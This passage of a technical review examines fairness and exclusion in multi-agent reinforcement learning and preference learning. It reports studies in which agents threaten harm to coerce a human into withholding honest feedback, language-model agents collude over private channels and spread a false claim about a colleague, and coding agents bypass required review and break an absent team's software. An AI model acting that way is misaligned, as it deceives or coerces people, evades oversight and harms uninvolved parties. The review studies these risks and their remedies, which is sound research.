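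The paper also proves a minimum gap between the policy trained on a single reward and a group's ideal policy. This minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the labels falls. If preferences stay fixed, reducing the group's share from one half to one tenth raises the minimum by 80%.

To remedy this, Chakraborty and colleagues infer which group each labeller belongs to, learn a reward for each group, and train the model for the worst-off group. For the same pair of groups, judged by the minority's standards, the model's answers then beat the untuned model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% under a single reward trained at 10 to 1. The majority's win rate also rose slightly, from 55% to 57.5%. GPT-4 judged the answers to only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The experiment also assumed honest labels, and labeller 1 could manipulate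 this same method.

Strategyproofness would not necessarily protect an honest minority. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, then calculated how each person would fare under different rules. Pooled RLHF left some of them worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. The strategyproof random dictatorship and a rule that maximised total welfare did too.

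### Whose views reward models reflect

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that published reward models also consistently favour some sociodemographic groups' opinions over others'. It compared the opinions that the models score highly with those of each group. Its measure of consistency, a rank correlation, averaged 0.67 on the OpinionQA dataset (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). This is good evidence of a shared pattern, but it doesn't show the cause, which could be the choice of labellers, the text the underlying models learned from, or something else.

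Choosing a reward model with a better test score may not reduce bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) focused on five models that score between 83.2 and 95.0 on RewardBench, the standard test. It also used a wider pool of 27 models to check whether such scores predict socially desirable preferences. It found that better models were not always less biased. Most of the five date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

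### Agents that interfere with another agent's teacher

So far the people giving feedback have acted on their own initiative, but an agent could also pressure a person into giving feedback that changes what a different agent learns. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment about vaccines.

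Two teams each consist of a person and an artificial agent. The people know what they want, but the agents have to infer it from what the people say. If a person gives weight θ to vaccine type 1, the team's reward is

θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines made of each type. The agents can make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One agent can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the person on the other team withholds honest feedback. That person's best response is to give in, so their own agent never learns what they want.

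The proposed remedy is a shared value prior, a built-in assumption that people's preferences are similar. Under this assumption, the threatening agent can also learn something about its own team's reward from the other person's honest feedback, so it has a reason to listen instead of interfering.

In the example, the agent must assume that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 50 of each type is worth 50 to anyone, while making 90 of one type is worth 90θ or 90(1 − θ), so the even split is best for anyone whose θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, which is within 1/18 of one half. If the two people prefer different types, one θ is above one half and the other is below. If the values also differ by less than 1/18, both are in that range, and the even split is best for both teams.

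Suppose the assumption is false, and the people's values of θ are 0.9 and 0.2. The first person's agent learns that they prefer different types, wrongly concludes that both are nearly indifferent, and makes 50 of each. That is worth 50 to the first person, who would have got 81 from 90 vaccines of type 1. The second person benefits, getting 50 instead of 18. The prior therefore makes the first team worse off, although Ward and colleagues argue that designers would adopt it out of self-interest because it helps their agents learn. The prior could also hurt someone with unusual preferences, if their agent uses what other people want to fill gaps in what it knows about them.

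Even a correct prior may protect people only for a while. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that an agent will eventually learn all it can about its reward and then start manipulating. He was commenting on an informal account of the work by Ward (2022), also titled *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*. Ward agreed that this was a problem and was unsure about endorsing the prior, but thought it was the right type of solution. Keeping agents uncertain for longer might help, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time.

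Ward also proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and chooses that behaviour regardless of what the person wants, the behaviour carries no information about the person's preferences. An observer who cannot tell whether manipulation occurred has the same difficulty, even if the person acted freely.

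## How exclusion arises through partner choice, sanctions and coalitions

Agents can also exclude another agent directly, by refusing to work with it or share a resource with it. This can happen even if their reward gives every agent equal weight and is based on honest feedback.

Refusing a partner often benefits the group. In the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, harvests recovered only after the agents learned to knock one another out of the game. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) notes that ostracism has helped maintain cooperation in societies from hunter-gatherers to ancient Athens.

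The apple tree example shows why the threat of exclusion works. Suppose the two agents play many rounds, and an agent that strips the tree has to sit out the next one. If its partner holds back, the agent gets 5 apples and then 0, but it would have got 6 by holding back in both rounds. Missing one round is therefore enough to make stripping a bad choice. An agent that stripped the tree in the first round of a ten-round game and was banned for the rest would gain 2 apples and lose 27.

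Refusing to cooperate with an agent becomes unfair exclusion if the refusal is based on the agent's group instead of its conduct, if it punishes the agent for not giving what it never had, or if the agent has no way to regain cooperation.

### Reputation when one group is small

*Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) simulated 45 majority agents and 5 minority agents that met in pairs. In each meeting, one agent could give up 1 point of payoff so that the other gained 10. The donor could see only the recipient's reputation (good or bad) and whether they were in the same group. Each agent learned from its own payoffs when to help.

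A fixed rule, called a social norm, updated the donor's reputation after each meeting. The table shows the donor's resulting reputation under four norms.

| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern-Judging** | good | bad | bad | good |
| **Simple Standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Image Score** | good | bad | good | bad |
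| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under all four norms, an agent can regain a good reputation by helping an agent that has one, so none of the norms excludes anyone permanently. But under Shunning, a donor that meets an agent with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation itself, whether or not it helps.

Smit and Santos ran each simulation for 250,000 meetings and repeated it 50 times. They included a 1% chance of error whenever agents acted, assigned reputations or looked up reputations. They measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. Stern-Judging produced high cooperation and fairness. When they applied Stern-Judging within groups and Image Score between groups, some populations still became fair and cooperative, but often only the majority benefited from cooperation.

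Group size may help to explain this. The mixed norm applies the same rules to both groups, but 44 of a majority agent's 49 possible recipients belong to its own group, so Stern-Judging usually determines its reputation. For a minority agent, 45 of the 49 are outsiders, so Image Score usually determines its reputation. A minority agent that refuses to help a badly behaved outsider therefore damages its own reputation, while a majority agent can usually punish bad behaviour without doing so.

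Group size also makes this kind of exclusion hard to see in the overall cooperation rate. If every agent helped only its own group, donors would still help in about 82% of meetings. But a minority agent would get only one eleventh of a majority agent's average payoff, because it would rarely meet anyone willing to help it.

These results come from one simple game with fixed groups. The researchers chose the norms, and the agents learned only how to behave under them.

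### Choosing partners by colour

Reputations gave those agents some information about conduct. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues studied whether statistical discrimination arises when agents have to learn for themselves who makes a good partner. Statistical discrimination here means choosing partners by a visible trait that is correlated with the quality that matters.

Six players cross a river in two-person boats to reach apples. A player can paddle, which is fast if both partners do it, or flail, which is slow but works whatever the partner does. Paddling beside someone who flails brings a penalty. Paddling yields a higher reward than flailing if enough others paddle: in a group with three paddlers and two flailers, a sixth player gets about 800 by paddling and 490 by flailing.

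Before each race, players could see one another's colour, purple or teal, and a badge that identified each player for that episode only. They could learn who paddled by watching the boats or by sharing one. The researchers trained each learning agent among 20 bots with fixed behaviour. Half of the bots were paddlers and half were purple, but the link between colour and paddling varied from none to perfect. They then tested the agent in 50 episodes with new bots whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour.

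Their discrimination index compares choice by colour with choice by conduct:

D = |P_pc − P_tc| + |P_pd − P_td| − |P_pc − P_pd| − |P_tc − P_td|

P_pc is the number of times the agent shared a boat with a purple cooperator, P_td the number with a teal defector, and so on. If an agent rides 15 times with purple cooperators, 15 with purple defectors, and 5 with each kind of teal bot, the index is 10 + 10 − 0 − 0 = 20. If it instead rides 15 times with cooperators of each colour and 5 with defectors of each colour, the index is −20. An agent that chooses at random usually scores between −10 and 10, and one that chooses only by colour scores between 28 and 48.

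| | First of 2 races | Last of 2 races | First of 8 races | Last of 8 races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents without memory** | 17.8 | 21.4 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| **Agents with memory** | 17.8 | 14.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Memory and repeated races were both associated with less discrimination, and only agents with memory discriminated less in the last race than in the first. However, the low figure of 4.6 is an average across training communities, and discrimination varied widely between them. It rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the link between colour and paddling in training, and agents from the most biased communities chose partners almost entirely by colour.

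The agents could tell good partners from bad ones to some extent. They usually paddled, but they flailed or stopped rowing when they shared a boat with a defector. They made little use of this ability when choosing their next partner, even though the badges would have let them.

By the paper's formulas, that also lowered their own rewards. Suppose rowing with a cooperator is worth 3, rowing with a defector is worth 0, and half of the players of the preferred colour cooperate. Over eight races, an agent that chooses partners only by colour gets 12 on average. One that also leaves defectors gets about 21, and one that watches the other boats as well gets 22.5. Over two races the figures are 3, 3.75 and 4.5, so getting to know individuals gains less.

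If every purple bot in the training community cooperates, though, an agent that chooses partners by colour alone earns the full 24. Training then gives it no reason to learn a better rule, and a teal cooperator it meets later loses a good partner because of how other teal bots behaved.

Small reductions in bias helped in practice, although the theory predicted that they would achieve nothing because agents would fully exploit even a slight link between colour and behaviour. The swap test would also work here, with two players exchanging colours but keeping their behaviour.

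### An allocator that readmits players

The learned allocator that outlasted equal shares in simulation also withheld resources from players, both simulated and human. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) put 640 participants in groups of four for their first experiment. Each group shared a pool of 200 units. In every round, the allocator offered each player an amount, and the player decided how much of it to give back. Whatever they gave back grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200.

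The researchers compared the learned allocator with three fixed rules, using 40 groups for each. One gave equal shares. Another gave player i a share in proportion to what that player had given back in the previous round:

eᵢ = R × cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

where R is the size of the pool and cᵢ is what player i gave back. The third was an even mixture of the two.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active | Gini index of what players kept |
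|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| **Mixture** | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| **Proportional shares** | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| **Learned allocator** | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

The paper describes the last figure, 55%, as a share of the 26 games that lasted, but 55% of 26 is not a whole number. The figure is probably 22 of all 40 games. The Gini index was low under equal shares because the pools usually collapsed and left everyone with little.

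Under the proportional rule, a sanction can end up punishing players for being unable to give. A player who gives back nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, and so has nothing to give. The rule treats both failures to give the same way, although only the first was a choice. In one simulated game, three of the four players dropped out this way, leaving the fourth to sustain the pool alone.

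The learned allocator also cut off players who gave nothing back, but typically for only one to five rounds. It then made them a more generous offer, presumably to bring them back into the game. It was harsher when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules.

Koster and colleagues trained the allocator only to maximise the total that players kept, with no separate objective for fairness, using neural networks that imitated earlier participants. Readmitting players served that goal because a returning player could help to refill the pool. All players in this game were equally able to do this. An allocator with the same objective might be much less likely to readmit someone who could never give back much.

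The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the learned one. It mixes equal and proportional shares, giving equal shares a weight of (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. A player who gave nothing last round still receives 50 units when the pool is full, but only about 4.4 when it is at 180 and 0.07 when it is at 150. Players could give back only whole units, so a player offered less than 1 unit could give nothing back. By this formula, that happens to a player who has dropped out whenever the pool is below about 169, and they must then wait for the others to refill it.

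In a second experiment, the simple rule earned players about as much as the learned allocator and divided the earnings more equally. A retrained allocator later earned them somewhat more than the simple rule, but again divided the earnings less equally. Players still said they would rather play with the simple rule again, and judged it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation.

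Part of that preference may reflect the explanations players received. The researchers told players how the simple rule responded to the size of the pool and to what they gave back, but said only that the learned allocator aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Separating the effect of the explanations from the effect of the allocators would require a comparison with equally detailed explanations. The participants all came from the UK and the US, and the researchers collected no demographic data, so the study can't show whether the learned allocator excluded some kinds of people more often than others.

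### Coalitions among language-model agents

Agents built on language models can discuss plans with each other, so a few of them can agree to favour themselves over the rest. Two papers from 2026 measure how often such agents cooperate in ways their designers did not intend. Both papers prompt off-the-shelf models without training them on a learned reward, so the results are only indirect evidence of what agents would learn from such a reward.

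In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) look for coalitions inside teams that share an objective. The teams allocate software tasks, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. They measure a coalition's success using each agent's regret, which is how much more reward the agent could have had by acting differently while everyone else acted the same. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus that of the members. If members could each have gained 1 more and the others 4 more, the advantage is 3.

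This measure can miss exclusion. If a coalition has taken every good task, an outsider that picks the best remaining task has no regret, because it had no better option. An auditor would also need to compare the agents' rewards with their rewards in a team without a coalition.

The main experiment gave two agents a private channel and compared their team with one that had only a public channel. Some pairs received no instruction to collude, while others were told to maximise their joint reward. A language model read the conversations and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

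| Change after adding the private channel | Pairs without instructions to collude | Pairs told to maximise their joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition advantage rose** | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| **Collusion score rose by at least 1** | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The rise in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence of unprompted collusion. If the private channel had no effect and rises were as likely as falls, at least 11 models would show a rise about a third of the time. Coalition advantage increased by an average of 0.31 across all the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real change. The collusion score did rise reliably, by 0.51, so there is clearer evidence that the channel changed what agents wrote than that it changed their actions.

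GPT-4.1-mini was a possible exception. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 in a larger test with 50 random seeds. But the researchers had picked it because of its high result in the first test, and they call the finding exploratory. They also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel to coordinate on.

Coalitions with explicit instructions did better when they controlled something the others needed. In the hospital task, some coalitions were told to benefit themselves without lowering the overall result. Those made up only of departments had an average regret of 0.2 to 0.32 on a normalised scale (lower is better), while those that included the agent in charge of shared supplies had 0.08 or less. The overall result stayed close to that of an honest team, so a designer who watched only the group's total would have missed these coalitions.

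The same was true to some extent in the meeting task, where the researchers had some agents spread a false claim that one colleague was unavailable all week. The more agents repeated the claim, the more the others believed it, but the number repeating it had less effect on the team's joint reward.

### Favours at an absent team's expense

Agents can also harm outsiders without planning to benefit at their expense. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate programming tasks in a shared workspace, with no common reward. One agent needed changes to files that the other owned. The agents were told to send such changes to a reviewer, but the reviewer was unavailable for most of the experiment. The paper counts a favour whenever the owner made one of these changes without review.

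A third team depended on some of the same files but took no part. In the paper's "trap tasks", the most obvious change would break that team's software, although a safe alternative always existed. The researchers ran 50 sequences of tasks for each model in each of two conditions. The first two tasks in a sequence were either safe or traps, and the reviewer was still available during them.

| Model | Tasks with a favour, after safe / trap warm-ups | Favours on trap tasks that harmed the absent team, after safe / trap warm-ups |
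|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6-Luna** | 70.2% / 67.2% | 49.7% / 25.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 60.4% / 41.8% | 70.3% / 52.3% |
| **Gemini-3.7-Flash** | 43.2% / 34.0% | 75.2% / 42.5% |
| **Claude-Sonnet-5.5** | 29.0% / 29.2% | 0.0% / 1.4% |

About half of the favours came without a direct request to the owner. Owners rarely refused outright. When they did not help, they usually did nothing or expressed approval without making the change. Favours were even more common in a second benchmark based on real software projects, occurring in 69.8% of tasks, but the researchers did not measure harm to absent teams there.

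The absent team was much like an agent left out of the group's total, since neither agent's score included the team's losses. But the agents were told to help each other only in one follow-up test, and they were never rewarded for it. Rewarding them for helping a teammate might make favours more frequent, though the paper does not test this.

Choudhury and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-6-Luna. When they told agents to edit only what their own task required, favours fell from 86% of tasks to none. This protected the absent team, but the agents that needed a change completed none of their tasks because the reviewer was still unavailable.

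Two other remedies reduced harm while keeping most of the help. In a separate set of trap tasks, 43.9% of favours were harmful at first. A penalty for harming the absent team cut this to 24.1%, but the share of tasks with a favour also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Feedback that traced each failure to the code responsible cut harmful favours to 20.7% and raised the share of tasks with a favour to 87%. With only 20 sequences in each condition, the difference between 24.1% and 20.7% means little. But feedback reduced harm without any penalty, which suggests that agents caused much of the harm because they did not know how their changes affected the absent team.

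## Fairness terms in the reward, and where they misfire

The penalty for harming an absent team was a simple fairness term, a part of the reward that depends on how others fare. It dealt with one harm that the designers already knew about. More general terms compare the returns of all agents, so they can respond to unequal shares whatever the cause. To do this well, they must separate unfair gaps from gaps that only reflect differences between the agents, which two of the best-known terms fail to do.

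### Penalising gaps between agents

Inequity aversion, an idea from economics, lowers an agent's reward when it falls behind the others and also when it gets ahead. In the form that *Fairness over Equality* uses, agent i learns from

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is agent i's reward from the game, N is the number of agents, and eᵢ is a running total of agent i's recent rewards. Older rewards count for less in this total; in the paper's experiments, an apple counted for half as much after about six steps. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. Among equal agents, one that is far ahead has usually taken more than its share, and the β penalty gives it a reason to stop taking more.

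Social value orientation expresses the same comparison as an angle:

θᵢ = arctan(average e of the others / eᵢ)

The agent's reward falls by w|θ* − θᵢ|, where w is a weight, θ* is a target angle and θᵢ is the agent's actual angle, arctan(partners' average running total / own running total). A target of 45° corresponds to the agent's total equalling its partners' average. If the agent has a total of 4 and its partners average 3, its angle is about 37°, so the penalty is for a deviation of about 8°.

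The angle is ambiguous when rewards can be negative. An agent with a reward of 2 whose partners average −2 is at −45°, and so is an agent with a reward of −2 whose partners average 2. The first may be exploiting its partners and the second may be sacrificing itself for them, but both receive the same penalty.

### A prisoner with a longer sentence

*Fairness over Equality* uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma to show what goes wrong among unequal agents. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with player 1's first. Player 2's previous conviction adds five years to each of their sentences.

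| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Without a fairness term, each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose we add inequity aversion and player 1 cooperates. If player 2 also cooperates, player 2 is 5 behind player 1, so its reward is −6 − 5α. If player 2 defects, it is only 2 behind, and its reward is −5 − 2α. The penalty therefore raises player 2's gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α, so a larger α strengthens the incentive to defect.

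Player 1 has the shorter sentence in every outcome, so the term pushes it the other way, towards cooperation. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets −1 − 5β for cooperating and −8β for defecting, so it cooperates once β exceeds one third. The same threshold applies if player 2 defects. Player 1 therefore cooperates and player 2 exploits this by defecting, which gives them sentences of 3 and 5 years. The gap is 2 years, compared with 5 under mutual cooperation, where the sentences are 1 and 6 years, but the total rises from 7 years to 8.

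The researchers found related problems when they trained ten agents in Harvest, giving five of them a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other five 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. The researchers attribute this to the heavy penalty for earning less than others.

The penalty was heavy at their settings of α = 3 and β = 0.05. If all ten agents start with equal rewards and eat one apple each, a low-reward agent gets 0.5, but a penalty of 1.67 is subtracted because five others are now each ahead of it by 1, so it has a net loss even though all ten behaved identically.

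Social value orientation gave higher returns than inequity aversion, but the researchers conclude that the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward agents with their beams. Both types fired about equally often, yet the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Knocking out a high-reward agent narrows the reward gap, which the fairness term rewards.

### Three repairs and their weak points

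The first repair is to compare each agent with its own range. Before comparing running totals, the method rescales each one:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢ,min) / (eᵢ,max − eᵢ,min)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest totals the agent has had so far. In the prison example, mutual cooperation puts both players at 0.67, so neither gets a penalty. If player 2 defects against a cooperator, it moves to 1 and player 1 drops to 0. Player 2 then gets −5 − β for defecting, compared with −6 for cooperating, so cooperating gives it the higher reward once β exceeds 1.

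Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium after this repair. It leaves both players at 0.33, again with no penalty, and neither gains by cooperating first, so agents that start by defecting may keep defecting.

The second repair multiplies α, β or w by a separate factor for each agent, so that agents with more influence face larger penalties. The third removes the need to know everyone's rewards at all times. Each agent sees how well its visible neighbours are doing and gets from them their latest estimates for the agents it can't see.

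With all three repairs, the low-reward agents in Harvest became active again under inequity aversion, and the gap in time out of play disappeared under both methods. Cooperation also emerged faster in Coins, a two-agent game in which each agent can hurt the other by taking its coins. The experiments tested the three repairs together, so how much each one contributes is unknown.

Rescaling also changes what counts as fair. An agent can get a third of another agent's return and still count as equally treated if both are equally close to their own best. That is reasonable if the ranges reflect ability, but they may also reflect past exclusion. Suppose one agent has never had more than 1 apple because others guard the trees, and it has 1 now. Another has had as many as 10 and now has 8. If both ranges start at zero, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.8, so the excluded agent counts as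 better off under the fairness term.

An agent could also distort its range. If its running total is 4 and its highest so far is 5, it scores 0.8. If it had once collected enough to reach 10, it would score only 0.4. The others would then seem to be ahead, and the β penalty would push them to hold back. But the agent would also incur the α penalty for seeming to be behind, and in Harvest α was 60 times β, so the distortion would probably hurt the agent more than help it there. When agents share estimates, one false report can also spread from neighbour to neighbour. The experiments did not test either kind of distortion.

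The researchers set the factors for each agent by hand and compare them to progressive taxes, under which people who earn more contribute more. High-reward agents got three times as much per item as low-reward agents in both games, yet the factors under inequity aversion were 6 and 4 in Harvest and 12 and 4 in Coins. The researchers suggest that future methods could learn these factors, but give no rule for deriving them. Whoever sets the factors can burden a particular agent without changing anything else in the reward, so an auditor should ask for a reason for each one. It may also be unclear which agent has the advantage. In one of the dilemmas the researchers take from earlier work, one agent does better than its partner under mutual cooperation and worse under mutual defection.

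### Three ways to score an outcome

A designer can change the welfare function instead of penalising gaps. The table compares the functions using the earlier outcomes X and Y and two variants of X in which agent 3 gets a small return. It lists the product of the returns because this ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of the returns' logarithms.

| Returns | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
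| **10, 10, 0 (X)** | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **10, 10, 1** | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| **10, 10, 3** | 23 | 3 | 300 |
| **6, 6, 6 (Y)** | 18 | 6 | 216 |

The sum ranks Y last, while the minimum ranks it first and would still do so if the other two agents could have 1,000 apples each in return for agent 3 dropping to 5. The logarithmic rule never ranks an outcome in which somebody gets nothing above one in which everybody gets something, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. However, it ranks 10, 10, 3 above Y.

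Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, evaluate their agents with a formula that links the three rules:

U = Σᵢ rᵢ^(1 − a) / (1 − a)

Here rᵢ is agent i's return. Setting a to 0 gives the sum, setting it to 1 gives the logarithmic rule, and as a grows the ranking approaches that given by the minimum return. At a = 2, Y already ranks above 10, 10, 3. Somebody has to choose a, and that choice determines how large a gain to the others can justify a loss to the worst-off agent.

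Another option is the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest, multiplies them by decreasing weights and adds them up. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, Y scores higher than X (10.5 to 7.5), but with weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, X scores higher (17 to 16.2).

In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a learner on this function in a small simulation where it harvests four crops. There is only one agent, and the crops stand in for parties with competing claims. The table compares ordinary training with fairness training for three standard algorithms, with results averaged over five seeds.

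| Algorithm | Total reward, ordinary / fair | Reward from the worst-off crop, ordinary / fair |
|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | 700 / 483 | 0.01 / 52.12 |
| **A2C** | 600 / 614 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| **DQN** | 530 / 619 | 0.09 / 0.05 |

With PPO, the worst-off crop gained substantially, but the total reward fell by 31%. The same welfare function did not help that crop with the other two algorithms, so a good objective helps only if the learner finds a policy that satisfies it.

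Siddique and colleagues also tried to make trained policies fairer without retraining them. A second network estimates how each action would affect welfare, and the method makes the policy more likely to choose actions with higher estimates. This raised total reward with all three algorithms, but the worst-off crop still got no more than 0.22.

A designer also has to decide whether to apply the function to each episode's returns or to returns averaged over episodes. If the agents take turns getting no apples under X, the logarithmic rule ranks their average returns above Y. But the same rule gives every episode the lowest possible score when it is applied to episodes one at a time. Siddique and colleagues argue for using averages, although the theorem behind their method concerns the expected welfare of single episodes. Scoring single episodes is safer for an agent that needs some apples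 every time.

### Proportional fairness

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, turn the logarithmic rule into a training objective. Agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + c Σⱼ≠ᵢ log Vⱼ

where V is an agent's expected return and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the others. At c = 1, all agents share one objective, known as proportional fairness because it weighs percentage changes. Suppose the agents play Y in five episodes out of six and X in the sixth. Compared with always playing Y, agents 1 and 2 each gain 11% on average and agent 3 loses 17%. The percentages add up to a gain, so proportional fairness prefers the mixture.

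During training, the rule divides each agent's expected gain from an action by that agent's expected return, so one extra apple counts five times as much for an agent with an expected return of 2 as for one with an expected return of 10.

The paper works out how large c must be for mutual cooperation to be stable:

c ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

This applies when T is greater than R and all payoffs are positive. In the apple-tree example S is 0, so as a limiting case any c above zero is enough. If each agent got one extra apple whatever it did, T, R and S would be 6, 4 and 1, and c would have to be at least 0.29. With ten extra apples, the threshold is 0.55. The agents gain and lose the same number of apples in all three versions, but different percentages. The threshold therefore depends on where the designer puts zero, and the rule doesn't work if fines can push returns below zero.

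Xu and colleagues tested the rule on seven agents in Clean-up. With c at 1, the group harvested about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven agents got similar amounts. When trained on the plain sum, the group levelled off near 40 apples per episode. Only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini index was near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents.

Fairness therefore did not lower the total in this comparison. But the other agents harvested 120 apples, so the policy with the largest possible sum must harvest at least that many, and the agents trained on the sum had failed to find it. The researchers think that the shared sum gave each agent too little information about the effect of its own actions. Consistent with this, when they varied c, the total was highest at 0.7, and the group with c at 1 did worst on both total and equality.

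There is no proof that the training settles on a stable outcome. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the version that produced these results departs from the paper's mathematics. They add that apples were plentiful for seven agents, so the experiment did not test the rule under scarcity, when fair division matters most.

### Adjusting the learning step

Kim and Sycara keep the reward unchanged and change how agents learn from it. Each agent estimates two gradients, or directions for adjusting its policy, one to raise its own return and one to raise the group's average return. If they are compatible, the agent follows a weighted mixture of them. If they conflict, it takes the gradient of whichever return is currently lower and removes the part that works against the other.

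Suppose an agent is below the group average, with a gradient of (2, 0), while the group's gradient is (−1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives −2, and a negative result means the two gradients conflict. Removing the conflicting part of (2, 0) leaves (1, 1). A small step in that direction raises the agent's return and leaves the group's average almost unchanged.

Kim and Sycara prove that, with small enough steps, neither the agent's own return nor the group's average falls. They also prove that the gap between the two shrinks to zero, which would make all agents' returns equal if everyone used the method. The second result requires conflicts to keep recurring for as long as a gap remains, and they concede that this may not happen in practice.

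The first result does not protect every agent. If one agent's return rises while the group's average stays the same, the others together must lose what it gains. Such a transfer to an agent that is behind may be fair, but the rule does not ensure that the loss falls on the agents that are furthest ahead.

The researchers tested the method on three games with four random seeds each. In their version of Coins, 15 of every 16 coins are green. Either agent gets 1 for any coin it takes, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other agent 2. Each green coin that the red agent takes therefore adds 1 to its return and lowers the green agent's by 3. If the agents collect all 16 coins and the green agent leaves the red one alone, the three welfare functions choose different divisions:

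| Rule | Green coins taken by the red agent | Green agent's return | Red agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| **Logarithms** | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| **Minimum** | 3.5 on average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Full equality reduces the total return by at least 44% here. The new method gave the two agents almost identical returns, with a Gini index of 0.010, compared with 0.474 for agents trained on the group's average.

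In Clean-up, the method cut the Gini index from 0.558 to 0.223 while keeping about the same average return as training on the group's average. In Harvest, the index fell from 0.182 to 0.093 and the average return rose. Inequity aversion had an even lower index in Harvest, 0.087, but its agents earned little reward.

### A limit on inequity

A designer can also set a limit on inequity and maximise the total within it. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, allow each agent's return xᵢ to differ from the mean x̄ by a tolerance τ, expressed as a fraction of the mean. Anything beyond that is the agent's excess:

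eᵢ = max(0, |xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄)

The inequity score is half the sum of |eᵢ − ē|, where ē is the average excess. Training adds a penalty that grows while the score is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. Average inequity is within the limit if training reaches a solution that satisfies the constraint. The paper leaves to future work whether training converges when agents see only part of their environment.

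The formula has a serious flaw, because it can give an unequal division a perfect inequity score of zero. If four agents get 10, 10, 0 and 0, each is 5 away from the mean, so all have the same excess and the score is zero. With no tolerance, moving 3 units from the second agent to the third raises the score to 3, although the division is now more equal. In a group of two, the score is always zero. One of the paper's later proofs counts only excess above the mean, which would detect the inequality in the first example. Anyone using the method should therefore check which definition the code implements.

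In one experiment, four agents shared a single server. The researchers added the constraint to several existing training methods, two of which (FEN and SOTO) already aim at fairness. The table shows averages over 100 runs, without and with the constraint. SOTO without the constraint has two values, one for each of two versions.

| Method | Share of time the server was in use | Lowest agent's utility | Inequity score |
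|---|---|---|---|
| **COMA** | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 17.58 / 10.46 |
| **FEN** | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 10.90 / 7.43 |
| **SOTO** | 0.98 and 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 21.19 and 22.87 / 17.90 |
| **WQMIX** | 0.35 / 0.78 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 9.08 |

Nguyen and colleagues report that the constraint cut inequity by about 20% to 60% across their experiments while preserving the total. That holds for the first three rows, which lost at most 3 percentage points of server use. But even with the constraint, the agent with the lowest utility got almost nothing, while the highest utility was between 0.52 and 0.85. With WQMIX, the server did much more work, but inequity rose sharply and the lowest utility halved. A minimum share would protect an agent that needs the server better than a limit on the inequity score would.

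### Penalties for gaps between groups

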